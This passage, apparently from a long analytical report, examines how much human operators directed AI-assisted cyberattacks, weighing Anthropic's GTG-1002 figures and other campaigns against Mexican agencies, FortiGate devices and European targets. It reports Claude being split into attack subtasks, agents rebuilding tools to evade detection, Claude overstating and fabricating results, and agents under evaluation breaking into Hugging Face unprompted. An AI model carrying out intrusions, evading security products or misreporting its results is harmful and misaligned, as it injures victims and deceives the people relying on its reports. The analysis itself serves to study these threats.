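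The attackers had built a scaffold around Claude Code. It divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It also collected the results, recorded each attack's progress and managed the move from one phase to the next. An attack could stop and resume over several days without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened.

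Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building this software was the hardest part of the operation and "human intensive". Once it was built, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. Under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, the system was a mixture of the two, because the attackers fixed the order of the phases in advance and Claude chose its own steps within each.

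### Who decided what

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | What people decided | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Which organisations to attack, and what to tell Claude about the purpose | Very little |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Nothing while it ran | Mapped the networks of several targets at once |
| 3. Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation | Found weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, and used them once it had approval |
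| 4. Stolen passwords and lateral movement | Whether to use the stolen credentials, and whether to enter particularly sensitive systems | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened |
| 5. Collecting data | What to exfiltrate and what to keep | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value |
| 6. Records and handoff | Apparently, which other teams should take over | Wrote records of the whole attack |

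The interventions that Anthropic describes are mostly approvals in phases 3 to 5. The operators' work in phase 1 was decisive, but it was not intervention because it came before Claude started on a target.

Klein said that after reconnaissance, Claude sent back a list of everything it had found on a target and waited for a person to review it before starting the next step. Anthropic contrasts GTG-1002's campaign with that of GTG-2002, a group it had reported on earlier in 2025, whose operators directed the work much more closely. But GTG-1002's operators were also in the loop in the strict sense, because the attack did not continue without their review.

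The operators sometimes did more than approve requests. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal, reprinted in Technology Magazine (2026), Klein said that besides telling Claude to continue or not to continue at these points, they wrote things like "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Such a hint points out an error without explaining it. Anthropic hasn't published how often operators refused a request or questioned a result, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they gave such hints regularly or only once.

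Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its continuing access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted, so more people may have joined after Claude had finished. Claude's records would have made the handover easier, since a new operator could read what the previous one had found. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were in those teams or whether they used AI, and its examples and timings don't include their work.

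### What Claude had done before anyone approved

A gate controls only what comes after it, and in both of Anthropic's detailed examples a good deal came before.

In the first example, Claude scanned a target, found a weakness, wrote an exploit for it, and tested the exploit on the target, whose response confirmed that it worked. The operator reviewed the findings and approved exploitation only after this test, so the approval covered using the exploit to get in but not trying it on the target. A penetration tester who had promised a client to ask before exploiting anything would probably have broken that promise by running the same test.

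In the second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results "to local system". It then analysed the data and wrote a summary, which the operator read before approving the "final exfiltration targets".

If the local system belonged to the attackers, Claude had copied the data out on its own before anyone approved its removal, within a phase that the operator had allowed to start, and the operator was only choosing what to keep. MITRE interprets the sequence differently. In its ATT&CK entry on the campaign, Claude stores the data locally and the operator approves a summary before anything leaves the victim, which means a person authorised the theft. Anthropic's wording is compatible with both versions. In either case, Claude had created the hidden account before the operator's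 review.

The scope of the approval to use stolen credentials is also unclear. Anthropic's overview says that people authorised the use of these credentials for lateral movement. Its account of phase 4 says that people reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems, while Claude tried the credentials across the network without direction, which meant logging in with them. Most likely, one approval allowed the phase to begin, and Claude asked again only for particularly sensitive systems. An operator who gave that first approval couldn't have known every machine it would cover.

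It is also unclear why the gates existed. Graham listed them among the campaign's limitations and said that the attack "fundamentally required" a person at these points. But the attackers designed the framework, and Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt to run it without approvals. The attackers may have needed the gates because Claude made mistakes, or an intelligence service may want its own staff to decide which foreign ministry to steal from, however reliable the agent is. If the gates were a matter of preference, a less cautious group could remove them and would give up only some control over the operation.

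### Checking what Claude claimed

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. According to Anthropic, the operators therefore had to check all of Claude's claimed results carefully, and this need remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

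Other people who build attacking agents have the same problem. In CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, compares a model told to find an exploit to a dog told to fetch a ball. The dog wants to please, so it may bring back a clump of leaves and insist that it's the ball. Ziegler also says that the amount of outside structure a model needs varies greatly by task.

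The review times that Anthropic gives leave little room for careful validation. In the first example, the operator took 2 to 10 minutes to review one to four hours of Claude's work and approve the next step. That is long enough to read a summary and question anything odd, but not to independently confirm much of the work.

The operators may have done the checking outside Claude. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it would have no record of an operator trying a password from his own computer. It based its estimate of Claude's share of the work on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It would therefore have missed most human work done in other software, and its estimate would understate the human share.

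The operators may instead have checked little and let Claude's next step expose the errors. A false password, for example, fails at the first login attempt. This would save the operators time, but a series of failed logins could alert the victim. It also wouldn't expose public information that Claude had described as secret, because someone would have to recognise that it was public.

### 80 to 90 percent of what?

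Anthropic and its staff have described the percentage in several ways. The company published a full report and a shorter post under the same title, and Graham gave Congress a spoken and a written statement.

| Where | What Claude did 80 to 90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report by Anthropic | "Tactical operations" and "all tactical work" |
| Summary post by Anthropic | "The campaign" |
| Graham's spoken statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security | Work that previously required people |
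| Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security | The campaign's "tasks" |

The word "tactical" excludes strategic decisions, such as whom to spy on and what to take, from the count. The summary post omits the word, so someone who reads only that post could reasonably conclude that Claude did most of the work, including the planning.

The full report also puts the human contribution at 10 to 20% of "total effort". The two ranges are shares of different things unless all the effort in the campaign was tactical, even though they add up to 100%. Anthropic defines neither term and gives no unit, so "effort" could mean hours, actions or something else.

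Graham's written statement comes closest to explaining the percentage. He said that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the tasks, and that people reviewed its outputs and directed it in the rest. This suggests that someone divided the campaign into tasks and assigned each one to Claude or to a person. The percentage would depend on how finely they divided the campaign, and Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks.

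### The human share of time

Anthropic's two examples do include times, so it is possible to calculate a human share for them. If an operator works for *h* minutes and Claude for *a* minutes, the operator's share is:

h / (h + a)

The ranges are wide, and Anthropic doesn't say which operator time goes with which Claude time. The operator's lowest possible share is calculated from the operator's shortest time and Claude's longest, and the opposite pairing gives the highest.

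| Example | Claude | Operator | Lowest share | Both times short | Both times long | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 14.3% |

The human share of time was therefore between about 1% and 14%. The extremes are unlikely, because an operator will usually need longer to read six hours of output than two. If short reviews followed short runs and long reviews followed long runs, the share was about 3 to 5%.

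That is well below the 10 to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic attributes to people. But across the two examples together, an operator would have reached 10% by spending only another 13 minutes (if all the times were short) or 37 minutes (if all were long). Choosing a target and checking Claude's claims could easily take that long.

The calculation treats the two columns as separate periods of work on the same job by one operator and one copy of Claude. The assumption of a single copy is doubtful, because the framework ran several at once. If five copies worked for an hour and the operator for ten minutes, the human share would be 14% of the elapsed time but only 3% of the combined working time. The calculation also treats an hour of Claude's time as equal to an hour of a person's, though Claude may do far more in an hour.

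The largest omission is the time spent building the framework. Suppose, for illustration, that two people built it in four weeks, or 320 working hours. That adds nearly 11 hours for each of the 30 targets. People would then account for just over half the total time, even if Claude spent the full ten hours on a target and the operator the full half hour. Anthropic gives no figure for this work, so the true share might be much smaller or larger. The human share would also shrink with every new target, since the attackers had to build the framework only once.

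The law firm Paul, Weiss told its clients in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* that Anthropic estimated human intervention in key phases at a maximum of 20 minutes. That figure is not a general limit, because it is the upper end for a single example, the extraction of one database. Other approvals and other targets would add to it.

Even so, the operators' total time could be small. If each of the 30 targets had needed the 2 to 10 minutes in the first example, the operators would have spent one to five hours in total, while Claude worked for 30 to 120 hours. This supports Klein's main point that one operator could take on far more than before. He and Graham estimate that the campaign would otherwise have required a team of about ten people.

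### Counting steps, requests and decisions

Anthropic's percentages fit better with a count of steps. In the first example, Anthropic lists 14 steps for Claude and 2 for the operator, who reviews the findings and approves exploitation, so the human share is 12.5%. In the second example, Claude has 9 steps and the operator has 2, so the human share is about 18%. Both shares fall within the 10 to 20% range, and the operator's steps match Graham's description of the human tasks as reviewing and directing.

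This may be a coincidence, since Anthropic doesn't say that it counted this way. The count also depends on how its staff wrote the lists. They grouped the 14 steps in the first example under five headings, and counting each heading as one step raises the human share to 2 out of 7, or 29%.

If the work were measured by the number of requests, people's share would be almost zero. In its summary post, Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. It corrected this the next day, 14 November 2025, to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At three per second, 3,000 requests would take less than 17 minutes. Technology Magazine still printed the uncorrected figure in January 2026.

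Even several requests a second is too fast for a person to type, so the operators can't have relayed each one by hand, as users of the first version of PentestGPT had to. The speed doesn't show who chose what to attack next, because a network scanner also sends requests faster than anyone can type after a person has told it where to look.

The summary post also gives the only published estimate of how often people were needed, "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" here probably means the attack on one target, because the full report says that operators began campaigns by inputting a target, and four to six decisions would hardly be enough to choose 30 targets. The estimate is consistent with the approvals that Anthropic describes and with CyberScoop's count of at least four human checks in Anthropic's diagram of the attack.

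People made far more than six decisions across the whole operation. Suppose five targets went through every gate, at four to six decisions each, and the other 25 needed only two each, one to select the target and one to review the reconnaissance. People would then have made 70 to 80 decisions. That is a modest number for a large espionage operation, but quoting "4 to 6" for the whole operation would understate it by more than a factor of ten.

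### An operation that kept office hours

The operators' working hours are another clue to how much Claude depended on them. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham wrote in his statement that they also took lunch breaks.

Anthropic uses these hours as evidence that the operators were in China. The schedule is also somewhat surprising for an agent that could work for hours with only a few minutes of human attention. An operator could have approved several attacks at 6 p.m. and read the results the next morning, in which case the activity would have continued through the evening.

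Anthropic may have looked only at when people typed messages, in which case Claude could have kept working through lunch. Or the operators may have chosen to run Claude only while they were at their desks, as a careful penetration tester would. But if Claude's activity stopped when people left, the approval gates delayed the attackers by more than the minutes spent reviewing requests, because a request made at 6:05 p.m. on a Friday would have waited until Monday.

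### What outsiders still can't see

Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's account as soon as it appeared. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated or how often people had to intervene.

Later publications answer part of this. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the campaign and says the attackers used Claude Code for 22 of them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, attributes 30 techniques to GTG-1002 and names three that aren't in MITRE's list, including a form of remote login. Anthropic therefore probably knows more about the individual tasks than it put in the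 original report.

A list of techniques doesn't show how often Claude used each one, how often it failed or who suggested it. MITRE mentions an operator's approval only once, before exfiltration, and otherwise refers to "minimal human involvement". Guru and colleagues don't give the number or timing of approvals in the campaign. The best answer to Easterly's question about how often people had to intervene is still "perhaps 4-6".

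Other critics wanted technical evidence that they could check. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their systems. A security specialist who writes as "djnn" made the same objection in a post quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, and said Anthropic had also left out a list of ATT&CK techniques, the names of the tools and advice on who was at risk.

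MITRE has since supplied the techniques, as have Guru and colleagues, but neither has supplied the indicators. Klein said that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others under information-sharing agreements. That may help defenders in those organisations, but everyone else has to trust Anthropic. Anthropic could in principle have published the indicators. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators in a report on another group that it suspected of using language models.

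Indicators of compromise, such as an attacker's IP address, would do little to settle the argument about how autonomously Claude acted, however. A company that found one in its logs would know that someone had broken in, but a login that Claude chose looks the same to the victim as one that a person ordered. The evidence of who made the decision is in the operators' messages and their timing, which only Anthropic and the attackers have.

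### Anthropic's motives

The harshest criticism concerned Anthropic's reasons for publishing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He was responding to the US senator Chris Murphy, who had called for tougher AI regulation after reading about the attack, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card calls the whole thing a "marketing stunt".

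Anthropic had something to gain. Its report recommends that security teams start using AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. Graham asked Congress in his testimony for more government testing of models and for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released open models that stricter rules might have restricted.

Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, and it may have done so when it changed "tactical work" in the full report to "the campaign" in the summary post. That doesn't show that the underlying account is false. Anthropic also published facts that weaken its headline claim, including Claude's made-up results and the need for human approval. Klein told CyberScoop that the attack was "not fully automatic". A company that only wanted to make its model look powerful could have left these facts out, though Anthropic may have included them to look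 trustworthy.

Graham repeated the main claims under oath, which makes deliberate invention less likely but doesn't make the estimated percentage any more precise.

The later publications have essentially the same source as Anthropic's 2025 report, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. Klein co-wrote the 2026 analysis, which gives GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic designed the score and calculated it from its own classifiers and intelligence. MITRE's entry follows Anthropic's account closely and adds no evidence from victims.

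### Was it just ordinary automation?

Attackers automated their work long before language models existed. Beaumont pointed out that the techniques in the report were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Andy Piazza of the security company Palo Alto Networks told CyberScoop that AI was lowering the skill attackers needed but was not producing new kinds of attack.

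Anthropic's full report says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Anthropic's Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Guru and colleagues observe that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, a number comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk groups in their data, and that several low-risk groups used more. They attribute its maximum risk score to the way it connected the techniques, with Claude carrying out one step after another and deciding what to do next. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, similarly describes the attacks as basic and the orchestration as new.

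The disagreement is therefore about what Claude contributed between tool runs. An ordinary script can scan a network, try a list of stolen passwords and copy a database, but it can't easily write an exploit for a weakness its programmer hadn't foreseen or pick out the commercially sensitive documents from a mass of stolen files. Anthropic says Claude did both. If so, Claude replaced some human judgement as well as manual work. But the company has published no exploit, transcript or sorted list of documents from the campaign, so readers can't judge how good that work was or how much of it the operators had to redo.

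*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* raises a different doubt, that a few successes among dozens of targets are too few to reveal a dangerous new capability. The success rate was low, but no comparable figure exists for a human team attacking the same organisations, and an intelligence service may be satisfied with a handful of major companies and government agencies. A low success rate also does not show who did the work, since Claude could have carried out 90% of an operation that mostly failed.

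Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get 90% of what they wanted from the models when other users got flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. Anthropic's own account partly resolves this discrepancy, because the attackers also had to deal with hallucinations and most of their attacks failed.

ARTEMIS's second place in the university test is better evidence, since ARTEMIS used models from the same year. That result makes it believable that Claude could do most of the technical work against GTG-1002's targets. The test can't confirm the 80 to 90% figure, because university staff had eased the defences and ARTEMIS didn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

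## How much people directed other reported campaigns

GTG-1002's operators mostly approved steps that Claude proposed. In other campaigns reported since 2025, attackers kept giving the AI orders, carried out its plans themselves, or left agents running for hours or days. Few published accounts count interventions, so readers usually have to infer the operator's role from what the operator asked for and what the AI did without being asked.

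### Directing the work throughout

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and extort money by threatening to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Most ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

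Anthropic published simulated versions of Claude Code's summaries of its work, and these give an idea of the operator's orders. In one, the operator first asks Claude to connect to remote access points and identify the organisations they belong to. Several companies appear as "abandoned targets", and the main focus is a government financial institution. The operator also asks Claude to repair its tools, find the financial systems and obtain citizens' records. If the operator made these requests as the work went on, each one after the first was an intervention. The requests resemble the ordered sub-tasks that helpers gave agents in experiments.

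The operator left many decisions to Claude within those orders. A file of standing instructions listed preferred techniques and a seven-step checklist for each new network. Anthropic calls the file a guide and says Claude still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Claude also studied victims' finances to work out a suitable ransom and wrote "profit plans" with several options, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling its data or threatening individual donors. Someone still had to choose among the options, but Anthropic doesn't say how often the operator followed Claude's recommendation.

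In another simulated summary, the operator had switched off confirmations and wanted Claude to act immediately. GTG-2002's operator therefore seems to have given many orders and approved few individual steps, whereas GTG-1002's operators gave few orders but approved moves between phases. Counting only approvals would make GTG-2002's campaign look more autonomous, although Anthropic considers it the more closely directed of the two.

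OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Claude could have done this while the operator closely directed every phase, though the quotation alone could easily suggest that the operator did nothing after the start.

### A thousand prompts in Mexico

In a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code to work inside the agencies' networks and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The security company Gambit Security recovered material from servers the attacker had controlled. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), this material contained 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led AI to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

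The operator wrote one prompt for about every five commands, or 32 prompts per session. If the prompts were spread evenly over the nine agencies, each agency accounted for about 120. For GTG-1002, Anthropic estimated four to six critical decisions per target. Prompts and critical decisions are different measures, since a prompt can be a detailed plan or just "continue", but an operator could hardly write 120 prompts about one victim without following the attack fairly closely. At one minute per prompt, the operator would have spent 18 hours typing and thinking, and at five minutes, about 91 hours.

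Security companies have nevertheless described such attacks in nearly opposite terms. Gambit called the Mexican breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation", in a document quoted by Thomson Reuters. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) summarises another Check Point report, describing intrusions with thousands of commands over dozens of sessions and "minimal human direction". Check Point's description fits the record of the Mexican breach well, though it may also cover other intrusions.

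The same count can support both descriptions. If each prompt and each command counts as one action, AI performed 83% of the actions in the Mexico campaign. That is within the 80 to 90% that Anthropic reported for GTG-1002, but the operator of the Mexico campaign gave instructions throughout.

The prompts also weren't entirely the operator's own work. Check Point Research says that GPT-4.1's analysis was used to task new Claude sessions, so the operator was partly relaying direction from one model to another. It is unclear how much he added or corrected. Claude also sometimes took steps that no prompt had requested. For example, after it gained full control of a civil registry server, it copied a file of password data. This was consistent with a long reference text on penetration testing that the operator had put in the standing instructions, so he had still influenced the step.

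Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines another part of the campaign, an attack on the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, helped Gambit investigate. The operator told Claude to gather intelligence across the utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected this network to the systems that monitor and control the water infrastructure, recognised its importance, and chose it as a target. It then researched the product and tried many passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had previously intended to attack industrial systems or knew much about them.

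Within the utility the operator had chosen, Claude identified the most dangerous target, an assessment Dragos says it made "independently". Dragos doesn't say whether the operator approved the password attempts. Most of the about 350 files it analysed were scripts, which are better evidence of what Claude built than of what the operator said.

Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Check Point Research attributes the attack to a single operator, whereas Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. If several people shared the work, each put less effort into the prompts, but the total amount of human direction was the same.

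### A person who followed the AI's plans

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group used AI mainly for planning and programming. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices (firewalls that protect company networks) in over 55 countries within six weeks. The attacker left plans, notes and victims' details on a publicly accessible server, so Amazon's investigators could read them.

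The AI's plans contained step-by-step instructions, estimates of time and success, and prioritised trees of tasks. They resembled what PentestGPT gave its users in 2023, and they cited academic research on AI agents that attack computers. The attacker then tried to carry out the plans. In one case, he gave a model the entire layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach systems that his existing tools couldn't.

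This attacker often had no useful correction to offer when the model went wrong, unlike the expert testers in the first PentestGPT experiment, who had to keep silent. AWS judges that he couldn't debug a failed exploit or find another approach when the standard ones failed. His notes record patched services, closed ports and weaknesses that didn't apply to the system he was attacking. He usually responded by moving to an easier victim, so his most important intervention was probably abandoning attacks.

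The number of devices, 600, is weak evidence of how autonomous the AI was. Scripts scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried common passwords, and Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the devices. AI helped write the attacker's tools, but scripts like these can run without a model making any decisions.

The Bissa Scanner platform, which Check Point Research describes in the same digest as the Mexican breach, divided the work in a similar way. It exploited a known flaw in websites, with more than 900 confirmed compromises. The operator used Claude to understand and repair the scanner's code and to decide which of the access it gained was most valuable. The scanner itself broke into the sites, so an operation can need very little human effort per victim even when the AI isn't attacking anyone directly.

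### Several levels of autonomy in one operation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations varied in how much the AI did on its own. Some people used Claude as an engineering assistant, while others chose the targets themselves and told it to carry out the attacks. In the most autonomous operations, groups of agents worked for hours or days with minimal human input. The table shows how people and agents divided the work in five of the cases.

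| Group | What people did | What ran with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Made each targeting decision, directed work inside networks, refined the workflows | Renewing stolen access and copying victims' cloud files |
| GTG-50020, criminal | Wrote a scope file for each target | Testing and exploiting web applications |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | Built workflows, read their output, joined in intrusions | Collecting public material on a schedule |
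| GTG-50014, criminals linked to ShinyHunters | Set general goals and made extortion demands | Nearly all the work of one data theft |
| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | Built tools and gave agents tasks | Much of the reconnaissance and exploitation |

GTG-20006 appears at two points in Anthropic's range of human involvement. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government, armed forces or drone industry. Anthropic uses it as the example of attacks in which a person made "each individual targeting decision" and Claude then ran commands and collected passwords. But the group also had scheduled jobs that ran without human involvement, renewing stolen access tokens (which let the holder use an account without logging in again) and copying files from victims' cloud storage.

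In the group's phishing, which used deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access, AI workflows registered internet addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims. The operators mostly stepped in to change the stored instructions when a workflow needed improvement. A single autonomy level for GTG-20006 would therefore hide the differences in the operators' role: they directed the work inside victims' networks, maintained the phishing workflows, and could be asleep while the cloud copying continued.

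When a security product detected one of GTG-20006's tools, AI agents changed and rebuilt the tool until the product no longer recognised it. That task would normally take a programmer, so it is better evidence of AI taking over a judgement than renewing a token every hour, which ordinary software could do.

GTG-50020 ran two systems, which Anthropic labels "human-directed" and "autonomous". In the human-directed system, the operator kept a scope file for each target. The file started a workflow in which several agents looked for weaknesses and exploited them in parallel. The workflow then tested whether the access worked, added the findings to a growing report, and moved to the next target. In the autonomous system, the operator pointed an open-source testing platform at a victim's web applications, and agents attacked them "without human supervision".

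The two systems' labels differ more than their descriptions do. In both, a person named the target and agents did the technical work. Writing a scope file before the agents start isn't an intervention, and Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an agent repeated the tests. If an agent did, the human-directed system could have run for a long time with no direction beyond the scope file. But the operator may have read the report and revised the file between targets, which would justify calling the system human-directed.

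People's influence on GTG-50020 is clearer in the campaign's overall aims. The group had specialised in hotel booking and financial technology companies, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from one victim. It then turned to AI companies and attacked about 30 of them in roughly four days, repeating one successful approach with small changes. Its stated aim was to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. The group chose this new aim itself, though an agent may have made the small changes for each company.

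GTG-10007 had thirteen agents that collected material on a fixed schedule without human intervention. This is the clearest example of unattended work in the September report, but the agents were downloading publicly accessible pages, such as US military documents and contract notices. Such material may be useful to an intelligence service, but collecting it did not involve breaking into a system.

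Other GTG-10007 workflows were closer to an attack. One searched chosen sectors for exposed systems, checked them against known weaknesses, and used the findings from each round to add targets for the next. Another searched network device software for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The operators built these workflows and read the results. They became active again when an automated attack got into a network or when they gained access through a weak password.

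Anthropic says the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China, although the group targeted about fifty organisations worldwide. It also says the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. If both statements are exact, a workflow took those records without an operator working hands-on, and the theft would be a more serious example of autonomy than the thirteen collecting agents. Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion, and it may be using "hands-on" in a narrower sense.

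Anthropic describes the group as a team with several parallel lines of work and says that two of the operators were undergraduates. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for flaws to two Chinese undergraduates, which may understate the number of people involved.

### Agents that did nearly all the work

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several clusters of criminals who appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for over 40 companies. According to Anthropic, AI agents "performed nearly all of the work".

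"Nearly all" is as undefined as "80 to 90%". The rate of about one token set a minute doesn't show how much human help the agents needed. Finding the tokens in an unfamiliar system is the harder job, and Anthropic doesn't break down the 34 hours in a way that would show how much help the agents needed with it.

In Anthropic's general description of these criminals, an operator would give the AI a broad goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open. The AI examined the system, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and repeated the process until it had finished. Often the operator didn't understand the victim's systems and left the details to the AI. Such an operator can stop the attack or change its goal, but can't easily correct a technical mistake.

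GTG-50014 used Claude differently in another break-in at a software provider. The attacker found and exploited the flaw, and Claude helped him understand the provider's interfaces and build tools to copy data in bulk. Claude's role here was closer to that of the engineering assistant at the other end of Anthropic's range.

GTG-50029 was one French-speaking person who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The attacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. That is a higher proportion than GTG-1002's "handful" out of about 30, though party and think tank websites may well have been easier to enter than GTG-1002's targets.

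This attacker used a framework to help manage subordinate agents, which did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The agents therefore did some of the validation that GTG-1002's operators had to do themselves. Anthropic puts the operation at the autonomous end of its range, with "minimal human input or supervision".

The attacker seems busier in the detailed account. He and Claude developed and debugged an exploit in a single session, and it succeeded against at least four websites. He built another tool on the spot when he discovered a weakness that made it possible. Later he combined stolen and leaked records into a service for looking up people connected with a political movement by name. Agents most likely searched many targets while the attacker stayed involved wherever something looked promising. In that case, "minimal" would describe his effort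 per target better than his total effort.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no person directed the attack. Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots* counts roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Unlike this attack, even the most autonomous campaigns in Anthropic's September report had someone behind them who wanted the victims' data or money.

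### The decisions people kept

Anthropic describes growing autonomy but says people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what they found and reviewing results. This fits most of the cases. Attackers have reason to keep these decisions, since leaving them to an agent may bring victims they don't want or data they can't sell.

But people can choose targets by setting a rule for finding victims, without necessarily thinking about each one. One ShinyHunters affiliate had software download 1.8 million phone apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. He could still decide which of the companies it found to attack. GTG-10007's searches began with chosen sectors and then added targets automatically.

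In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that AI was making decisions about both targeting and monetisation. It based this on the GTG-2002 case, in which Claude calculated the ransoms. A year later, it said that people had kept control of those decisions. Attackers may have become more careful, or the two reports may describe different parts of the same arrangement, in which Claude proposes a ransom and a person decides whether to demand it.

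Anthropic also cautions that more autonomy doesn't mean more harm. Several of the most serious compromises in the September report came from operations in which a person directed every step, although the report doesn't identify them. The Mexican breach supports this point, since the attacker gave one prompt for every five commands and, according to Gambit, stole nearly 195 million taxpayer records. By contrast, GTG-10007's thirteen unattended agents were collecting public web pages.

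Anthropic attributes this to economics, since autonomy lowers the cost of an attack but barely changes the value of the stolen data. An attacker with a valuable target can afford to supervise every step. Cheap, unattended attacks make more sense against victims who were previously not worth attacking, so the main effect may be more attacks on smaller organisations. None of these reports measures whether that has happened.

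### What most attackers used AI for

Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable or new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Its study of 832 banned accounts is broader. Guru and colleagues selected these from a larger number of accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to identify the techniques involved. The sample therefore probably underrepresents people who gave up early or revealed little of their purpose.

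Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. In 69% of the 832 accounts, they had it develop tools or other capabilities, nearly always malware, and in 65% they used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used it to work through remote services such as remote login. Most of the others presumably either moved through victims' networks themselves or never got that far, but the study doesn't show how many did each.

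About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but the choice of tool is not evidence of autonomy. Claude Code can run an attack, but it is also convenient for writing programs, which is how many of these people seem to have used it. Accounts that used the ordinary chat interface had about the same risk scores as those that used agentic tools.

Between the first and second halves of the year studied, tool development became 12% less frequent, while searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skills using Claude in live operations. Their data ends in March 2026, before some of the cases in the September report.

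Other companies have also seen attackers move from preparing with AI to using it in live operations. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) summarises research by Larsen's team at Google, which found attackers building AI into their operations instead of only asking it for help. The team also identified the first criminal it knows of to use a zero-day exploit that was probably developed with AI's help. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* covers a Gambit study of three unrelated attackers. One, a suspected ransomware operator, used Claude Code during break-ins at six organisations in late June 2026.

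Live use of Claude doesn't show how much a person directed the work. The 54 accounts in Anthropic's study could include both a person who asked Claude for one command at a time and a person who told it to take over the whole network and left it unsupervised.

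## Ways of counting human involvement

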